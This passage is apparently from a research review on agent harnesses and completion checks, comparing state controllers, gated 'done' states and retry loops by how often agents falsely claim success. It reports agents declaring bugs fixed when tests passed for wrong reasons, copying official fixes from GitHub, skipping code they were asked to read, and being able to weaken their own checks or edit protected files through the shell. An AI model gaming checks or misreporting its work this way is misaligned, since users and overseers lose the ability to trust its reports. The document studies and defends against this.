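Saving the state outside the model matters more as runs get longer. *NORA* (2026), a research agent built on Claude Code, keeps the current phase, round, scores and status in a small file because a new Claude Code session starts without the previous session's context. Without the file, a crash in the third of five revision rounds would make the agent start again from the first.

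*Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) describes several older business software tools that do the same job in different ways. Temporal records every step in a log and recovers by replaying it, DBOS keeps the workflow's state in a database, and AWS Step Functions has developers declare the workflow as a state machine. Replay is exact only if the workflow code always does the same thing with the same inputs. A language model may answer differently the second time, so a harness has to reuse the model's recorded answer instead of asking again.

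Saved state can still mislead an agent about what it has done. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested five agent frameworks by interrupting and restarting them, without a language model. After a crash, LangGraph repeated work it had already recorded as complete. CrewAI also repeated completed steps, contrary to its documentation. If a repeated step sends a refund, the customer gets two, but the agent's record may show only one.

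Khan found a similar problem with human approvals. When several processes resumed the same paused LangGraph run at once, each could carry out the approved action. In 36 of 40 test conditions, every process did so. Khan's repair makes each process claim the approval in a shared database before it acts, so only one can proceed.

### Machines that models write

Wu and colleagues needed a person who understood the task to design each controller. Since then, researchers have had models do some of this work. In Zhang and colleagues' MetaAgent, a model reads a general description of a type of task and defines the agents, the states and the conditions for moving between states. The first drafts often failed because they had too many states, and information had to pass through a long chain of agents. A model therefore compares every pair of states and merges those whose roles are too similar, until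 no more can be merged. *Codified Finite-state Machines for Role-playing* (2026) has a model write the machine's logic as code, which a program can run without relying on the model to keep track of the state.

In StateM, Qin and colleagues let the agent help run and revise its controller. The state machine is stored in a "runbook", a text file that both the agent and the user can read and edit. Its states are broad phases, such as planning, implementation and review, and the agent works freely within each. To move on, the agent has to request the next phase. The harness checks that the runbook defines that move and that the conditions for leaving the current phase are met, and only then records the change. If a check fails, the agent stays in its current phase and is shown the reason.

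The harness checks some of these conditions by running commands, while others only require the agent to confirm that it has done something. Qin and colleagues call the second kind self-attestation rather than verification. They also warn against letting an agent weaken or delete the user's checks, since an agent that can change the conditions for finishing can easily meet them.

### Do strong models still need a fixed workflow?

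Critics argue that state controllers were built for weaker models and now get in the way. The most direct evidence is *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, 2026), which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on three customer-service procedures, the longest with 55 steps. In one condition, LangGraph guided the model through the procedure one step at a time. In the other, the model had the whole procedure in its prompt and managed its own progress. Each condition had 200 conversations per procedure with a simulated customer, and a model judged the results.

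| Procedure | Failed with LangGraph | Failed with the procedure in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 24% | 11.5% |
| Zoom support | 9% | 0.5% |
| Insurance claims | 17% | 5% |

A second judge, GPT-4.1, also rated task success higher without LangGraph for all three procedures. Putting everything in the prompt cost 30% to 40% more per conversation, although it needed fewer model calls.

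The controller in this experiment used a model to choose the next step wherever the procedure branched. In the insurance conversations, wrong choices made the agent skip phases or loop, two failures that controllers are supposed to prevent. The model also saw only the instructions for the current step. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against this kind of controller, but it doesn't test one that uses code to choose the next step or lets the model see the whole plan. The conversations also involved no real tools or databases, and Dennis and colleagues accept that a controller may still be useful in conversations that do.

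Results for minimal harnesses show a similar pattern. mini-SWE-agent gives the model a command line and little else. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, lists scores for it and other harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. With GPT-4o, the best result came from Agentless, a fixed pipeline, which solved 38.8%, while the more open-ended SWE-agent solved 23.2%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the minimal harness scored 52.8% and the vendor's own harness scored 63.7%. With Gemini 3 Pro, the gap was two points. The minimal harness reached 82.6% with GPT-5.5. These scores come from separate reports, so the narrowing trend is more reliable than any single gap.

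Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, made a more careful comparison. They ran seven models in mini-SWE-agent, Claude Code and OpenCode, and repeated many of the runs unchanged to see how much results vary by chance. No harness was consistently best. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harness changed 13% of outcomes, and so did rerunning the same harness. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

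Some pairs of model and harness were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other harnesses on a larger set of tasks, probably in part because it did not let the model continue after a response hit the length limit. With another model, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a similar pattern for three open-weight models, where the harness explained 0.3% of the variation in outcomes and the task explained 32%. In both comparisons, the harness could greatly affect cost.

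But the harnesses in these two comparisons are general-purpose products, and none makes the agent pass through fixed stages designed for the task. The comparisons show that a strong model can do well with a very simple loop, but they don't test whether required stages would help.

Qin and colleagues tested required stages on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. GPT-5.5 solved 92.1% with StateM, compared with a published 83.1% without it, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.3%, compared with 84.9%. Qin and colleagues agree that four of GPT-5.6 Sol's successes should not count, which lowers its score to 94.4%. Excluding all nine runs flagged for possible cheating lowers it to 93.3%.

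The improvement can't all be attributed to the state machine, because the runbook also contained advice and checks that Qin and colleagues had developed from failures on the same benchmark. On one DNA insertion task, GPT-5.5 went from no successes to five out of five. The hidden check for such tasks accepts an insertion position that the instructions do not specify, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that repeated feedback can add this kind of convention to a runbook.

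The gains were much smaller on new tasks. With runbooks written for six types of business work, GPT-5.6 Luna's average score across types rose 5.6 points on the tasks used to develop the runbooks but only 0.6 points on held-out tasks. Over both sets, scores rose 12 points on budget approvals but fell 3 points on code refactoring and 4 points on online-shop stock. The refactoring runbook had led the model to spend too much effort keeping old code compatible and too little finishing the requested changes. A runbook written for GPT models also slightly lowered DeepSeek-V4 Flash's score on Terminal-Bench, from 82.7% to 82.0%, until Qin and colleagues adapted it. So critics are right that a badly fitted workflow can hold back a capable model.

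Controllers may also have benefits that completion rates do not measure. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, proposes, but does not test, that a few basic tools raise completion rates quickly, after which extra engineering mainly improves safety and ease of use. Some of those benefits are hard to get from a prompt. For example, a model can fail to follow an instruction to wait for approval before sending a refund, but a controller can withhold the refund tool until someone approves the refund.

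## What makes a "done" state trustworthy?

Even if a state controller requires a review, it can still let the model end the run by approving its own work. Deng's controller, Goal-Autopilot, prevents this with *gates*, which are executable checks that must run and pass before the controller moves on. It can reach its final state, DONE, only through these gates.

### From a goal to a chain of gates

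A run begins with one model call that turns the user's request into a plan. The model divides the work into an ordered list of states, writes a gate for each and adds a one-line definition of done. Every gate has to be a command that a computer can run, so "the code handles errors well" doesn't qualify. For the date parser, the plan might look like this:

| State | Work | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Write | Create the parser | The file exists and loads without an error |
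| Formats | Handle the three formats | A test with one valid date in each format passes |
| Rejection | Reject dates that do not exist | A test with a 32nd day in each format passes |
| DONE | None | None |

Before any work starts, an auditor compares the plan with the request and stops the run if a requirement seems to be missing. The harness then carries out the plan in small steps, which Deng calls ticks. Each tick starts a new model session with no memory of earlier ones and goes through the same routine:

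1. Load the state file, which holds the goal, the plan, the current state, the number of attempts and the history of the run.
2. Check on a background job, or take up the current state.
3. Do one piece of work.
4. Run the gate and record its literal result.
5. Move on if the gate passed. Otherwise, try a known fix or another informative step, up to a retry limit.
6. Save the state file and commit it to version control.

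If the retries run out, the controller records the failure and ends in a state called STALL, which is an honest stop.

A crash in the middle of a tick leaves the old state file intact, so the next tick can try again. Retrying is safe for editing a file but not for sending a refund, because the controller, like the frameworks Khan tested, could repeat a step it had already completed.

### Why the context does not grow

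In an ordinary loop, the harness sends the model the whole trajectory at every step. If each step adds *a* tokens, the prompt at step *t* has about *at* tokens, and a run of *T* steps processes about *aT*²/2 tokens in total. A tick reads only the state file. If that file never exceeds *c* tokens, the starting prompts of *T* ticks total at most *cT* tokens.

If a run took 100 steps and each added 1,000 tokens (invented but plausible numbers), the ordinary loop's last prompt would have 100,000 tokens and the whole run would process about 5 million. With a state file of 3,000 tokens, Goal-Autopilot would load 300,000 over the same 100 steps.

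The real saving is probably smaller. The state file includes the run's history, so its size stays constant only if something keeps that history short. Each new session also has to reread any project files it needs, which the ordinary loop may still have in its context.

Fresh sessions can also keep an agent from stopping too early. In a March 2026 engineering post on long-running apps, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up work as it neared what it believed was its context limit. Starting a fresh agent with handoff notes solved this, while summarising the old conversation did not fully solve it. The post adds that Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing this, so the developer dropped the fresh starts. However, Redwood Research still saw Opus 4.5 stop early.

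### The No-False-Success theorem

Deng proves that, under three assumptions, a run that ends in DONE has met the user's goal. Let *g(s)* be the condition that the gate of state *s* is meant to establish, *check(s)* the command that tests it, and *G* the statement that the goal is really met. The assumptions are:

1. *Gate soundness*: if *check(s)* passes, then *g(s)* is true.
2. *Floor enforcement*: the controller reaches DONE only along a path on which every check actually ran and passed.
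3. *Plan coverage*: if the gate conditions along that path are all true, then *G* is true.

Suppose a run has ended in DONE. Floor enforcement means that every check on its path ran and passed. Gate soundness then means that every gate condition on the path is true. Plan coverage means that those conditions together imply *G*, so the goal is met.

A gate may still fail correct work, but this cannot produce a false claim of success, because a failed gate only prevents the run from reaching DONE. At worst, the run reports less success than it achieved. The proof does not depend on the model's confidence in its work.

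The proof has a gap because a passing check shows only that a condition held when the check ran, and later work can undo it. For example, an agent fixing the date parser's rejection of impossible dates might break its handling of the slashed format, whose gate has already passed. This risk is realistic, since Cuadron and Gupta's agents often broke passing tests during repairs. Rerunning every gate just before DONE would largely close the gap.

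The theorem's logic takes only a few lines, so almost all of the difficulty is in its assumptions. Deng treats the first two as properties of the controller's code that unit tests can verify, and the third as something to measure. That is reasonable for floor enforcement, but gate soundness is harder to verify because it depends on what the gate is supposed to establish.

For example, suppose the date parser still accepts the invalid date 29 February 2025. Its file loads, it handles the three formats and it passes the tests that use a 32nd day, so the controller runs every gate and enters DONE. The agent's report that the parser is finished is false, although the agent was sincere, skipped no checks and misreported no results.

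The missing leap-year case breaks one of two assumptions, depending on what the last gate is meant to establish. If the gate is meant to establish only that its test passes, the gate is sound, but the plan doesn't cover the goal. If it is meant to establish that the parser rejects all dates that don't exist, the plan covers the goal, but the gate is unsound.

A better gate would compare the parser with an independent calendar library. The leap-year pattern repeats every 400 years, so the gate could try every combination of 400 years, 12 months and 31 days. An ordinary computer can check these 148,800 combinations quickly. This check would catch the bug even if nobody thought of testing 29 February, though someone would still have to think of using the library.

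### Tests that accept wrong work

The best evidence that ordinary tests can pass incorrect work comes from SWE-bench Verified, whose tests were mostly written by the projects' own developers to check one particular fix. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran stronger tests on 11,041 patches from the 30 top-ranked agents, all of which had passed the original tests, and 2,184 (19.8%) failed. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth. If the agents had claimed success whenever the original tests passed, about a fifth of their claims would have been false.

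To strengthen the tests, Yu and colleagues had a model write tests for code that the official fix affected but the existing tests never ran. They then had a model write subtly wrong patches that passed every existing test, along with new tests to reject them. In one Django task, the program had to hand a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used a text password, so 25 patches passed even though they didn't convert other values to text.

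Some of the 2,184 rejections may be mistakes, because models wrote the new tests and helped decide which patches were wrong. Yu and colleagues tried to limit this by loosening tests that demanded details of the official fix. The method found weaknesses at a similar rate in SWE-bench Pro, so that benchmark's harder tasks did not come with better tests.

A test can also pass for the wrong reason. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a Django task about flushing, which means sending out text that a program is holding back. The official test wrote some text, called the flush command, wrote more text and then checked whether a flush had happened at any point. A small Qwen model added a flush to every write but left the flush command itself broken. The writes triggered a flush, so the patch passed, and the agent reported the bug fixed. The patch also caused crashes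 with output objects that support writing but not flushing.

This case is a problem for the popular advice to write a test that fails because of the bug, save it, and prevent the agent from editing it. Anthropic's course on coding agents recommends this and says that a pass afterwards "is proof the bug is gone". The official flush test failed before the change and passed after it, and the agent had not altered it. But a correct patch from another model produced exactly the same results, so the test could not distinguish the two patches. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) addresses this by trying agents' tests on a pool of 82,579 correct and incorrect patches for 619 tasks, instead of only on the buggy program and one reference fix.

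Tests can also err in the other direction. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* found 141 of 731 tasks whose main defect was a test for something the instructions never stated, and 34 whose main defect was insufficient tests. In one of those 34, a cache that stored nothing passed. Overly demanding tests would cause underclaims, which the theorem allows, but weak tests could let false claims through.

### What an imperfect gate is worth

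No practical gate is perfectly sound, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that extra tests give only one-sided evidence: a patch that survives them has resisted the tests so far, but nobody has certified it for every input. It is still possible to work out how much a gate helps. Let *q* be the share of results that are correct, *t* the share of correct results that pass the gate, and *f* the share of wrong results that pass. If the agent claims success exactly when the gate passes, then:

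false share of claims = (1 − *q*)*f* ÷ (*qt* + (1 − *q*)*f*)

Suppose a gate passes 90% of correct results and 10% of wrong ones. If an agent gets 90 of 100 easy tasks right, it makes 81 true claims of success and one false one, so 1.2% of its claims are false. If it gets only 10 of 100 hard tasks right, it makes nine true claims and nine false ones, so 50% are false. A gate that looks reliable on routine work can therefore be much less reliable on work the agent usually gets wrong.

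Retries make false passes more likely. If each wrong attempt has a 10% chance of passing and the attempts are independent, an agent that cannot solve the task has a 65% chance of passing within ten attempts. Real attempts tend to resemble one another, so the true figure may be quite different, but any loop that stops at the first pass, including Goal-Autopilot and reflective retry loops, gives wrong attempts repeated chances to pass.

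### Checks that an agent can reach

An agent may also pass a check without doing the intended work, particularly if it can see the expected answer, edit the check or change the environment the check runs in. One frontier model copied official fixes word for word from GitHub on 351 of the original SWE-bench Pro tasks it solved. When *SWE-Bench Pro V2* blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

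The other 114 were not necessarily false claims, since a copied fix may work for a user. But their passing tests did not show whether the agent could solve the task itself, which the benchmark was meant to measure.

The revised benchmark cuts off network access, except to the model, while the agent works. It then applies the agent's patch to a clean copy of the project and tests it there, so other changes to the agent's environment don't carry over. This is a stronger safeguard than telling the agent not to touch the tests or blocking its file-editing tool. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* warns that even with that tool blocked, the agent can still change protected files through shell commands.

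Trail of Bits' *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a similar problem in security reviews. The company found that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, tended to skip parts of a codebase even when asked to read all of it. When Codex drafts a goal for its engineers, they now also ask it to identify lazy ways of meeting that goal and revise the criteria to exclude them before the run starts. They also built a tool that records which lines Codex has read.

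That record would have exposed many of the false claims in OverclaimBench. It is a good check on the claim "the agent read every line" but a poor check on "the code has no serious defects", because the OverclaimBench agents that touched every file still missed planted defects.

### Plans that drop a requirement

In Deng's early tests, the only confirmed false claims came from bad plans. The weakest model misread the request on three of seven small programming tasks and wrote gates for something else.

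| The user asked for | The plan required |
|---|---|
| `hello.py` and a file of passing tests | A file called `hellopy.py` that exists and runs, with no tests |
| `safearith.py`, which evaluates arithmetic and rejects malicious input | `safearithpy.py`, which adds two integers |
| `urldedup.py`, which treats differently written forms of the same web address as duplicates | `urldeduppy.py`, which removes only exact duplicates |

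The controller ran these gates correctly, they passed, and it reported success. Better gates for the planned work would not have helped, because the plan described the wrong work.

Deng's auditor has two parts. The first is a short program that uses no model. It checks that every Python file named in the request also appears in the plan. If the request mentions tests, the plan must mention tests, and if the request mentions rejecting something, the plan must contain a word such as "reject" or "ValueError". These rules caught all three bad plans in about a millisecond each.

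The second part is a language model that checks whether the plan refers to every concrete requirement in the request. Deng uses a different model from the one that wrote the plan and counts a garbled reply as a failure. This second check caught subtler errors than the first part, such as a counting exercise that ran to 100 instead of 15.

The auditor stops good runs as well as bad ones. Without it, the weakest model's seven runs ended in two true successes, three false claims and two honest stops. With either part switched on, all seven ended in honest stops. In a later pilot with both parts, the auditor blocked 7 of 28 runs by four better models, mostly on two tasks whose requests listed several things to reject. In the 3,150-run experiment that followed, it stopped 866 of the controller's 1,050 runs before any work began.

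The first part of the auditor also checks less than plan coverage requires. Its code searches both state descriptions and gates, so a requirement can pass even if no gate tests it. The rejection requirement passes if the word "assert" appears anywhere in that text, and most Python tests contain it.

The date parser's plan would pass these rules. It might well pass the model's review too, because the plan mentions rejecting nonexistent dates and the user never mentioned leap years. Deng accepts that gaps in meaning remain a risk even when the wording matches.

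Sometimes the request is incomplete. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) cites an inspection of 300 SWE-bench Lite tasks in which 10% lacked necessary information, such as an exact name that the hidden tests required. An auditor that compares the plan with the request cannot find a requirement that is missing from both.

### Completion checks in deployed coding agents

Anthropic and OpenAI have built several of these ideas into their coding tools, though often with a model in place of an executable gate.

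In November 2025, Anthropic described a harness for projects that last many sessions. According to a case study by ZenML, a machine-learning company, the first session sets up a feature list and other progress files for later sessions. In one project, the list had more than 200 features, all marked as failing. According to ericfode's summary in *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, the design responds to two problems. Later sessions saw existing progress and declared the whole project finished, and agents marked features complete without testing them end to end.

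The list helps with the first problem because it shows what remains. It helps less with the second because the agent updates the list itself. Anthropic stored the list as JSON, a structured data format that models overwrite less often than ordinary text, but a speaker at the AI Engineer conference noted that the format does not prevent destructive edits.

Anthropic's March 2026 post describes adding a separate evaluator. Before each block of work, the coding agent and the evaluator agreed on what "done" would mean, and for one block they set 27 criteria. The evaluator then used the finished app in a browser as a person would. If any score fell below a fixed threshold, the evaluator sent the work back to the coding agent with a list of faults.

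The developer compared this harness with a single agent on one request, a tool for making retro games. The single agent's app looked roughly as expected at first, but the game's characters did not respond to the controls. The full harness produced a playable game at more than 20 times the cost.

At first, the evaluator found real faults but dismissed them as minor and approved the work. The developer spent several rounds reading its logs and rewriting its instructions wherever its judgment differed from his, but it still missed bugs in parts of the app it had not explored thoroughly. Later, in a music program built with Opus 4.6, it caught a record button that switched on and off without recording anything. The developer concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost only on tasks the model cannot yet do reliably alone.

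Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has a lighter version of this called `/goal`. The user states a condition, and after each turn a small, fast model decides whether it is met, not yet met or impossible. Anthropic warns that this model works only from the conversation and does not run commands or read files. It can therefore reject a claim that the agent's own output contradicts, but it would probably accept the date parser after three passing tests.

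A Stop hook in Claude Code can come closer to Deng's gates. It can run a script whenever the agent finishes responding and send the agent back to work if the script reports a failure. But the default settings don't fully enforce the floor:

- If a hook script crashes, Anthropic explains, Claude Code usually lets the action go ahead unless the developer has set failures to block it.
- Claude Code overrides a Stop hook that has blocked the agent eight times in a row without a tool call in between, and ends the turn with a warning.
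- A sample script in the guide lets the agent stop if a hook has already sent it back. A developer who put tests after those lines would have a gate that the agent faces only once.

These choices are reasonable, since an agent that can never stop would waste money indefinitely. Ending a turn is also different from declaring success, but a harness or user may treat every ending as success. Gao describes an agent that made this kind of mistake. Its own edit prevented two test suites from starting, so neither returned a result, but it still reported the bug fixed. A gate has to require a recorded pass, because the absence of a failure may mean only that nothing ran.

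OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* describes a similar feature in which the working model itself marks the goal complete, but its instructions require it to compare the goal with concrete evidence first. Vaughan (2026), in *Goal Mode in Codex CLI*, adds that the model must make a checklist matching each requirement to evidence, and may not treat passing tests as sufficient if the goal asks for more. This addresses plan coverage more directly than a fixed test command does, but it relies on the judgment of the model that did the work. The harness records running out of budget as a separate status from completion.

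| Design | What decides that the work is done | Does it run a check itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-Autopilot | The gates in the plan | Yes |
| Feature list | The working agent | Only if the agent chooses to |
| Anthropic's separate evaluator | A second agent | Yes, by using the app |
| Claude Code `/goal` | A small separate model | No |
| Claude Code Stop hook with a script | The script, unless overridden | Yes |
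| Codex Goals | The working model | Only if the model chooses to |

The companies' guides explain how to use these features but give no false-claim rates, so we can't rank the designs by how well they work in practice.

### Goals that no program can check

Many requests have no test that a program can run to check whether the work is done. A user may want an attractive website, a convincing essay or a fair summary of a dispute. OpenAI advises against using a Codex Goal when it is unclear what counts as finished, which avoids the problem but excludes much of what people ask agents to do.

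One option is to replace the vague goal with narrower questions. In Anthropic's website experiments, the evaluator scored a design's coherence, originality, technical execution and ease of use instead of deciding whether it was beautiful, with examples the developer had scored himself. Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* describes a service built on the same idea, in which a separate grader compares the result with a written rubric and returns failures for more work.

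Such a grader can serve as a gate, but whether the gate is sound then depends on the model's taste. The developer sometimes preferred a middle version of a website to the last one, so higher scores did not always mean better work. The criteria also changed what the agent made, as when a phrase about "museum quality" pushed the designs towards a similar look. The evaluator could not hear the music program's output.

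The controller can also let the user check the result before entering DONE. In Advani's telecom tasks, the customer could see whether the phone worked, which may be why only 3% of failures ended in a success claim. User checks are much less suitable for a long security review than for results that a user can easily inspect.

The agent can also claim less than full success. OpenAI's guide describes an attempt to reproduce a finance paper whose random seeds and trained models were unavailable, so an exact reproduction was impossible. Codex had to report on each of the paper's claims separately, giving the evidence, how closely the result matched and what remained uncertain. For one hedging result, it reported a "close approximate reproduction" and listed the missing material. A program could check that every claim has an entry and that the files cited as evidence exist, but not whether "close"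 is accurate.

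## Which method makes fewer false claims on the same tasks?

Researchers have mostly compared reflective retry loops and state controllers by how many tasks they complete. Deng's evaluation of Goal-Autopilot, the controller that can finish a task only by passing gates, also compares how often each design falsely claims success.

### Three systems on 70 tasks

Deng tested Goal-Autopilot and scripted versions of Reflexion and StateFlow on the same 70 programming tasks. Reflexion represented the reflective retry loop, and StateFlow represented a state controller that can finish without passing an executable gate.

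Twenty of the tasks were traps, small functions for which the obvious code is wrong. In a typical one, the agent must join a file name to a folder without letting the result point outside the folder. Python's standard function for joining paths isn't safe here, because it drops the folder if the file name starts with a slash. The other 50 tasks came from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects.

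Each system tried each task five times with each of three models, for 1,050 runs per system. A run could last up to ten minutes, and a held-out check then tested the result. The table gives the false-claim rates.

| | Runs per system | Goal-Autopilot | Reflexion | StateFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All runs** | 1,050 | 0.95% | 8.10% | 25.05% |
| Trap tasks | 300 | 1.67% | 2.67% | 3.33% |
| SWE-bench Lite | 750 | 0.67% | 10.27% | 33.73% |
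| Small frontier model | 350 | 2.86% | 22.29% | 64.57% |
| Mid-range coding model | 350 | 0% | 1.14% | 4.00% |
| Mid-range reasoning model | 350 | 0% | 0.86% | 6.57% |

On the trap tasks, the three systems made 5, 8 and 10 false claims, and the difference between Goal-Autopilot and StateFlow is not statistically significant. Almost all of the overall gap comes from SWE-bench Lite, where Goal-Autopilot made 5 false claims, Reflexion 77 and StateFlow 253.

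Most of the false claims also came from the small frontier model, the strongest of the three models. It made all 10 of Goal-Autopilot's false claims, 78 of Reflexion's 85 and 226 of StateFlow's 263. A weaker model may seldom get far enough to claim anything, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the small frontier model was less honest than the others.

### Reflexion made fewer claims, not better ones

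The false-claim rate falls if a system simply claims success less often, so the comparison also needs the number of true claims.

| | Goal-Autopilot | Reflexion | StateFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| True successes | 80 | 92 | 293 |
| False success claims | 10 | 85 | 263 |
| Underclaims | 32 | 199 | 6 |
| Honest stops | 928 | 674 | 488 |
| **False-claim rate** | 0.95% | 8.1% | 25% |
| **False share of claims** | 11% | 48% | 47% |

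Deng's table lists 85 true successes for Goal-Autopilot, but the correct number is probably 80. Deng also reports that Goal-Autopilot succeeded in 26.67% of the 300 trap runs and in none of the SWE-bench Lite runs, which makes 80 successes. Using 80 instead of 85 also lowers the sum of its outcomes from 1,055 runs to 1,050.

StateFlow's false-claim rate is three times Reflexion's, but it also claimed success more often, in 556 runs compared with Reflexion's 177. Almost half of each method's claims were false, so a single report of success is about equally likely to be false whichever method produced it.

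The two systems also produced correct results in similar numbers of runs, 299 for StateFlow and 291 for Reflexion, counting underclaims. But StateFlow reported 293 of its correct results, while Reflexion reported only 92.

Reflexion therefore looks much like the hypothetical "quieter agent", which withholds claims at random. A random 32% of StateFlow's claims would include, on average, 93 true claims and 84 false ones, and Reflexion made 92 true claims and 85 false ones. These totals provide no evidence that reflection helped the agent tell its good results from its bad ones, although they could hide differences between models or types of task.

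The number of claims may differ partly because the two scripts defined a claim of success differently. In Deng's version of Reflexion, the agent ended by declaring the task complete or incomplete, while in the StateFlow version, reaching the final state counted as the claim. A different closing instruction might have changed Reflexion's false-claim rate a lot without changing how the agent worked on the tasks.

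Goal-Autopilot has a much lower share of false claims, at 11% overall, but the share differs sharply between the two sets of tasks. On the trap tasks, it made 80 true claims and 5 false ones, so only 6% were false. On SWE-bench Lite, which uses real bugs, it solved nothing and rarely claimed success, but all five of its claims were false.

Deng reports true successes by task type only for Goal-Autopilot, so it is unclear whether StateFlow's claims on SWE-bench Lite were any more accurate. The published totals are consistent with anywhere from 46% to 99% of StateFlow's claims on those tasks being false.

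### Most of Goal-Autopilot's runs never started

Of Goal-Autopilot's 928 honest stops, 866 came from the auditor, before any work began. Only 184 of the 1,050 runs got past it.

The auditor had its greatest effect on SWE-bench Lite, where 745 of Goal-Autopilot's 750 runs were honest stops and the other five were false claims. Only 62 of Goal-Autopilot's honest stops in the whole experiment had a cause other than the auditor, so the auditor must have blocked at least 683 of the SWE-bench Lite runs. The agent therefore worked on a real bug, and could have faced a gate, in at most 67 runs. It solved none of the tasks, so a program that refused them all would have solved just as many and made five fewer false claims.

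StateFlow had neither Goal-Autopilot's required gates nor its auditor, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the gates from that of the auditor. Deng treats StateFlow as a version of Goal-Autopilot without the gates and concludes that the gap between them isolates the gates' effect, but most of the gap on SWE-bench Lite may come from the auditor's refusals.

Deng's explanation for why the two weaker models made no false claims with Goal-Autopilot has the same problem. Deng says these models could not write code plausible enough to pass the audit, but the auditor reads only the request and the plan, before the agent has written any code.

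Deng doesn't examine why the auditor blocked so many of the bug reports. A likely reason is its rule that the plan must include every Python file named in the request. Bug reports often include error messages that list many files, most of which the fix never touches. If this is the cause, the auditor blocked them mostly because of how the requests were formatted, not because the plans were bad.

In a small early comparison without the auditor, Deng had three weaker models each attempt seven small tasks, once with Goal-Autopilot and once with a plain ReAct loop.

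| 21 runs per system, no auditor | Goal-Autopilot | Plain loop |
|---|---|---|
| True successes | 6 | 16 |
| False success claims | 3 | 2 |
| Underclaims | 5 | 2 |
| Honest stops | 7 | 1 |

Deng discounts both of the plain loop's false claims. In one, the agent wrote correct code but saved it in the wrong place. In the other, it produced nothing and exited normally, which the harness recorded as "done". The empty run would still have misled a user who relied on the recorded status. Goal-Autopilot's three false claims came from plans that left out parts of the request.

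Gates alone did not reduce false claims here, and the agent finished far fewer tasks, but this is weak evidence because there were so few runs. A larger test could run Goal-Autopilot without its auditor or give StateFlow the same auditor. Deng has released the results of individual runs, so someone could also compare the three systems on only the 184 combinations of task, model and repeat in which Goal-Autopilot started work.

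### Smaller problems with the experiment

Deng counted three runs as honest stops, but they were false success claims because Goal-Autopilot had recorded them as done and the held-out check had rejected them. Including them raises the number of false claims from 10 to 13 and the rate to 1.2%. Another 12 runs left unreadable state files. Even if all 12 were false claims, the rate would be 2.4%, still well below Reflexion's 8.1%.

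The first time Deng ran the experiment, every baseline run quit within a second because the program that runs the agent rejected one of its settings. The baseline scripts hid the error and the harness recorded each run as done, so both baselines appeared to make false claims in every run. Deng removed the setting, changed the rules for what counted as a claim and reran all 2,100 baseline runs.

Deng kept Goal-Autopilot's original runs because they used a different script that did not have the bug. That is reasonable, but it means the baselines ran later, under rules Deng wrote after seeing the first results. Deng also points out that nobody would have questioned a bug that produced a more plausible rate, such as 30%. This is a good reason for another group to repeat the experiment.

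The confidence intervals are probably too narrow because they treat the five repeats of a task as independent. Deng ran the models at temperature zero, which makes a model give nearly the same output each time. The gap on SWE-bench Lite is too large to be explained by the similarity between repeats.

The results may also not apply to stronger models. In an earlier test, the small frontier model and a larger one solved all seven small tasks and made no false claims, both with Goal-Autopilot and with a plain loop. Current agents also solve most of the similar bugs in SWE-bench Verified. If agents fixed most of the bugs in an experiment, the methods could rank very differently, because there would be fewer failures to misreport and more correct work for an auditor to block.

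### Other experiments that count false claims

Two agent designs sometimes admitted failure in the AppWorld runs that Advani studied. The reflective design writes a whole program and then revises it, while the other works through function calls. Among failed runs with an explicit status, the reflective design claimed success in 74.9% and the function-calling design in 77.3%.

| | Reflective design | Function-calling design |
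|---|---|---|
| Runs | 2,340 | 1,170 |
| True successes, share of runs | 15% | 20% |
| No status written, share of runs | 35% | 19% |
| False-claim rate | 37% | 47% |
| False share of claims | 71% | 70% |

The reflective design had a lower false-claim rate mainly because it more often stopped without writing a status. Its success claims were no more reliable than the other design's. The pattern matches Deng's experiment, but these two designs differ in more than reflection, and the models are old.

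*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) compared seven harnesses on 16 retail tasks from tau2-bench, with six models and 1,547 runs. One harness resembled a reflective retry loop in that it evaluated the agent's work and had it repaired. Another, the orchestrator, resembled a state controller in that it controlled which tools the agent could use and in what order. A third added a final verifier that could reject a finished run but not send it back for more work.

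| Harness | Correct result | Wrong result accepted as complete |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 37.9% | 58.3% |
| Evaluate and repair | 36.2% | 57.0% |
| Orchestrator | 41.9% | 56.8% |
| Prewritten plan | 48.1% | 50.2% |
| Final verifier | 40.2% | 21.0% |
| Plan, repair, orchestrator, memory and verifier | 35.9% | 18.3% |

Neither the repair loop nor the orchestrator made much difference to the share of wrong results that got through. The final verifier cut that share by almost two thirds, for less than a cent per run. It rejected 83 of 137 wrong results, but also 16 of 92 correct ones. If every correct result it let through counts as a success claim, the false share of claims falls from about 61% with the minimal harness to about 39% with the verifier.

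Zhang, Xu and Chen counted a run as claiming completion if the conversation ended normally, whatever the agent had told the customer. An agent that apologised for failing and said goodbye would therefore count too. If the repair loop had made agents admit failure more often, these figures would not show it.

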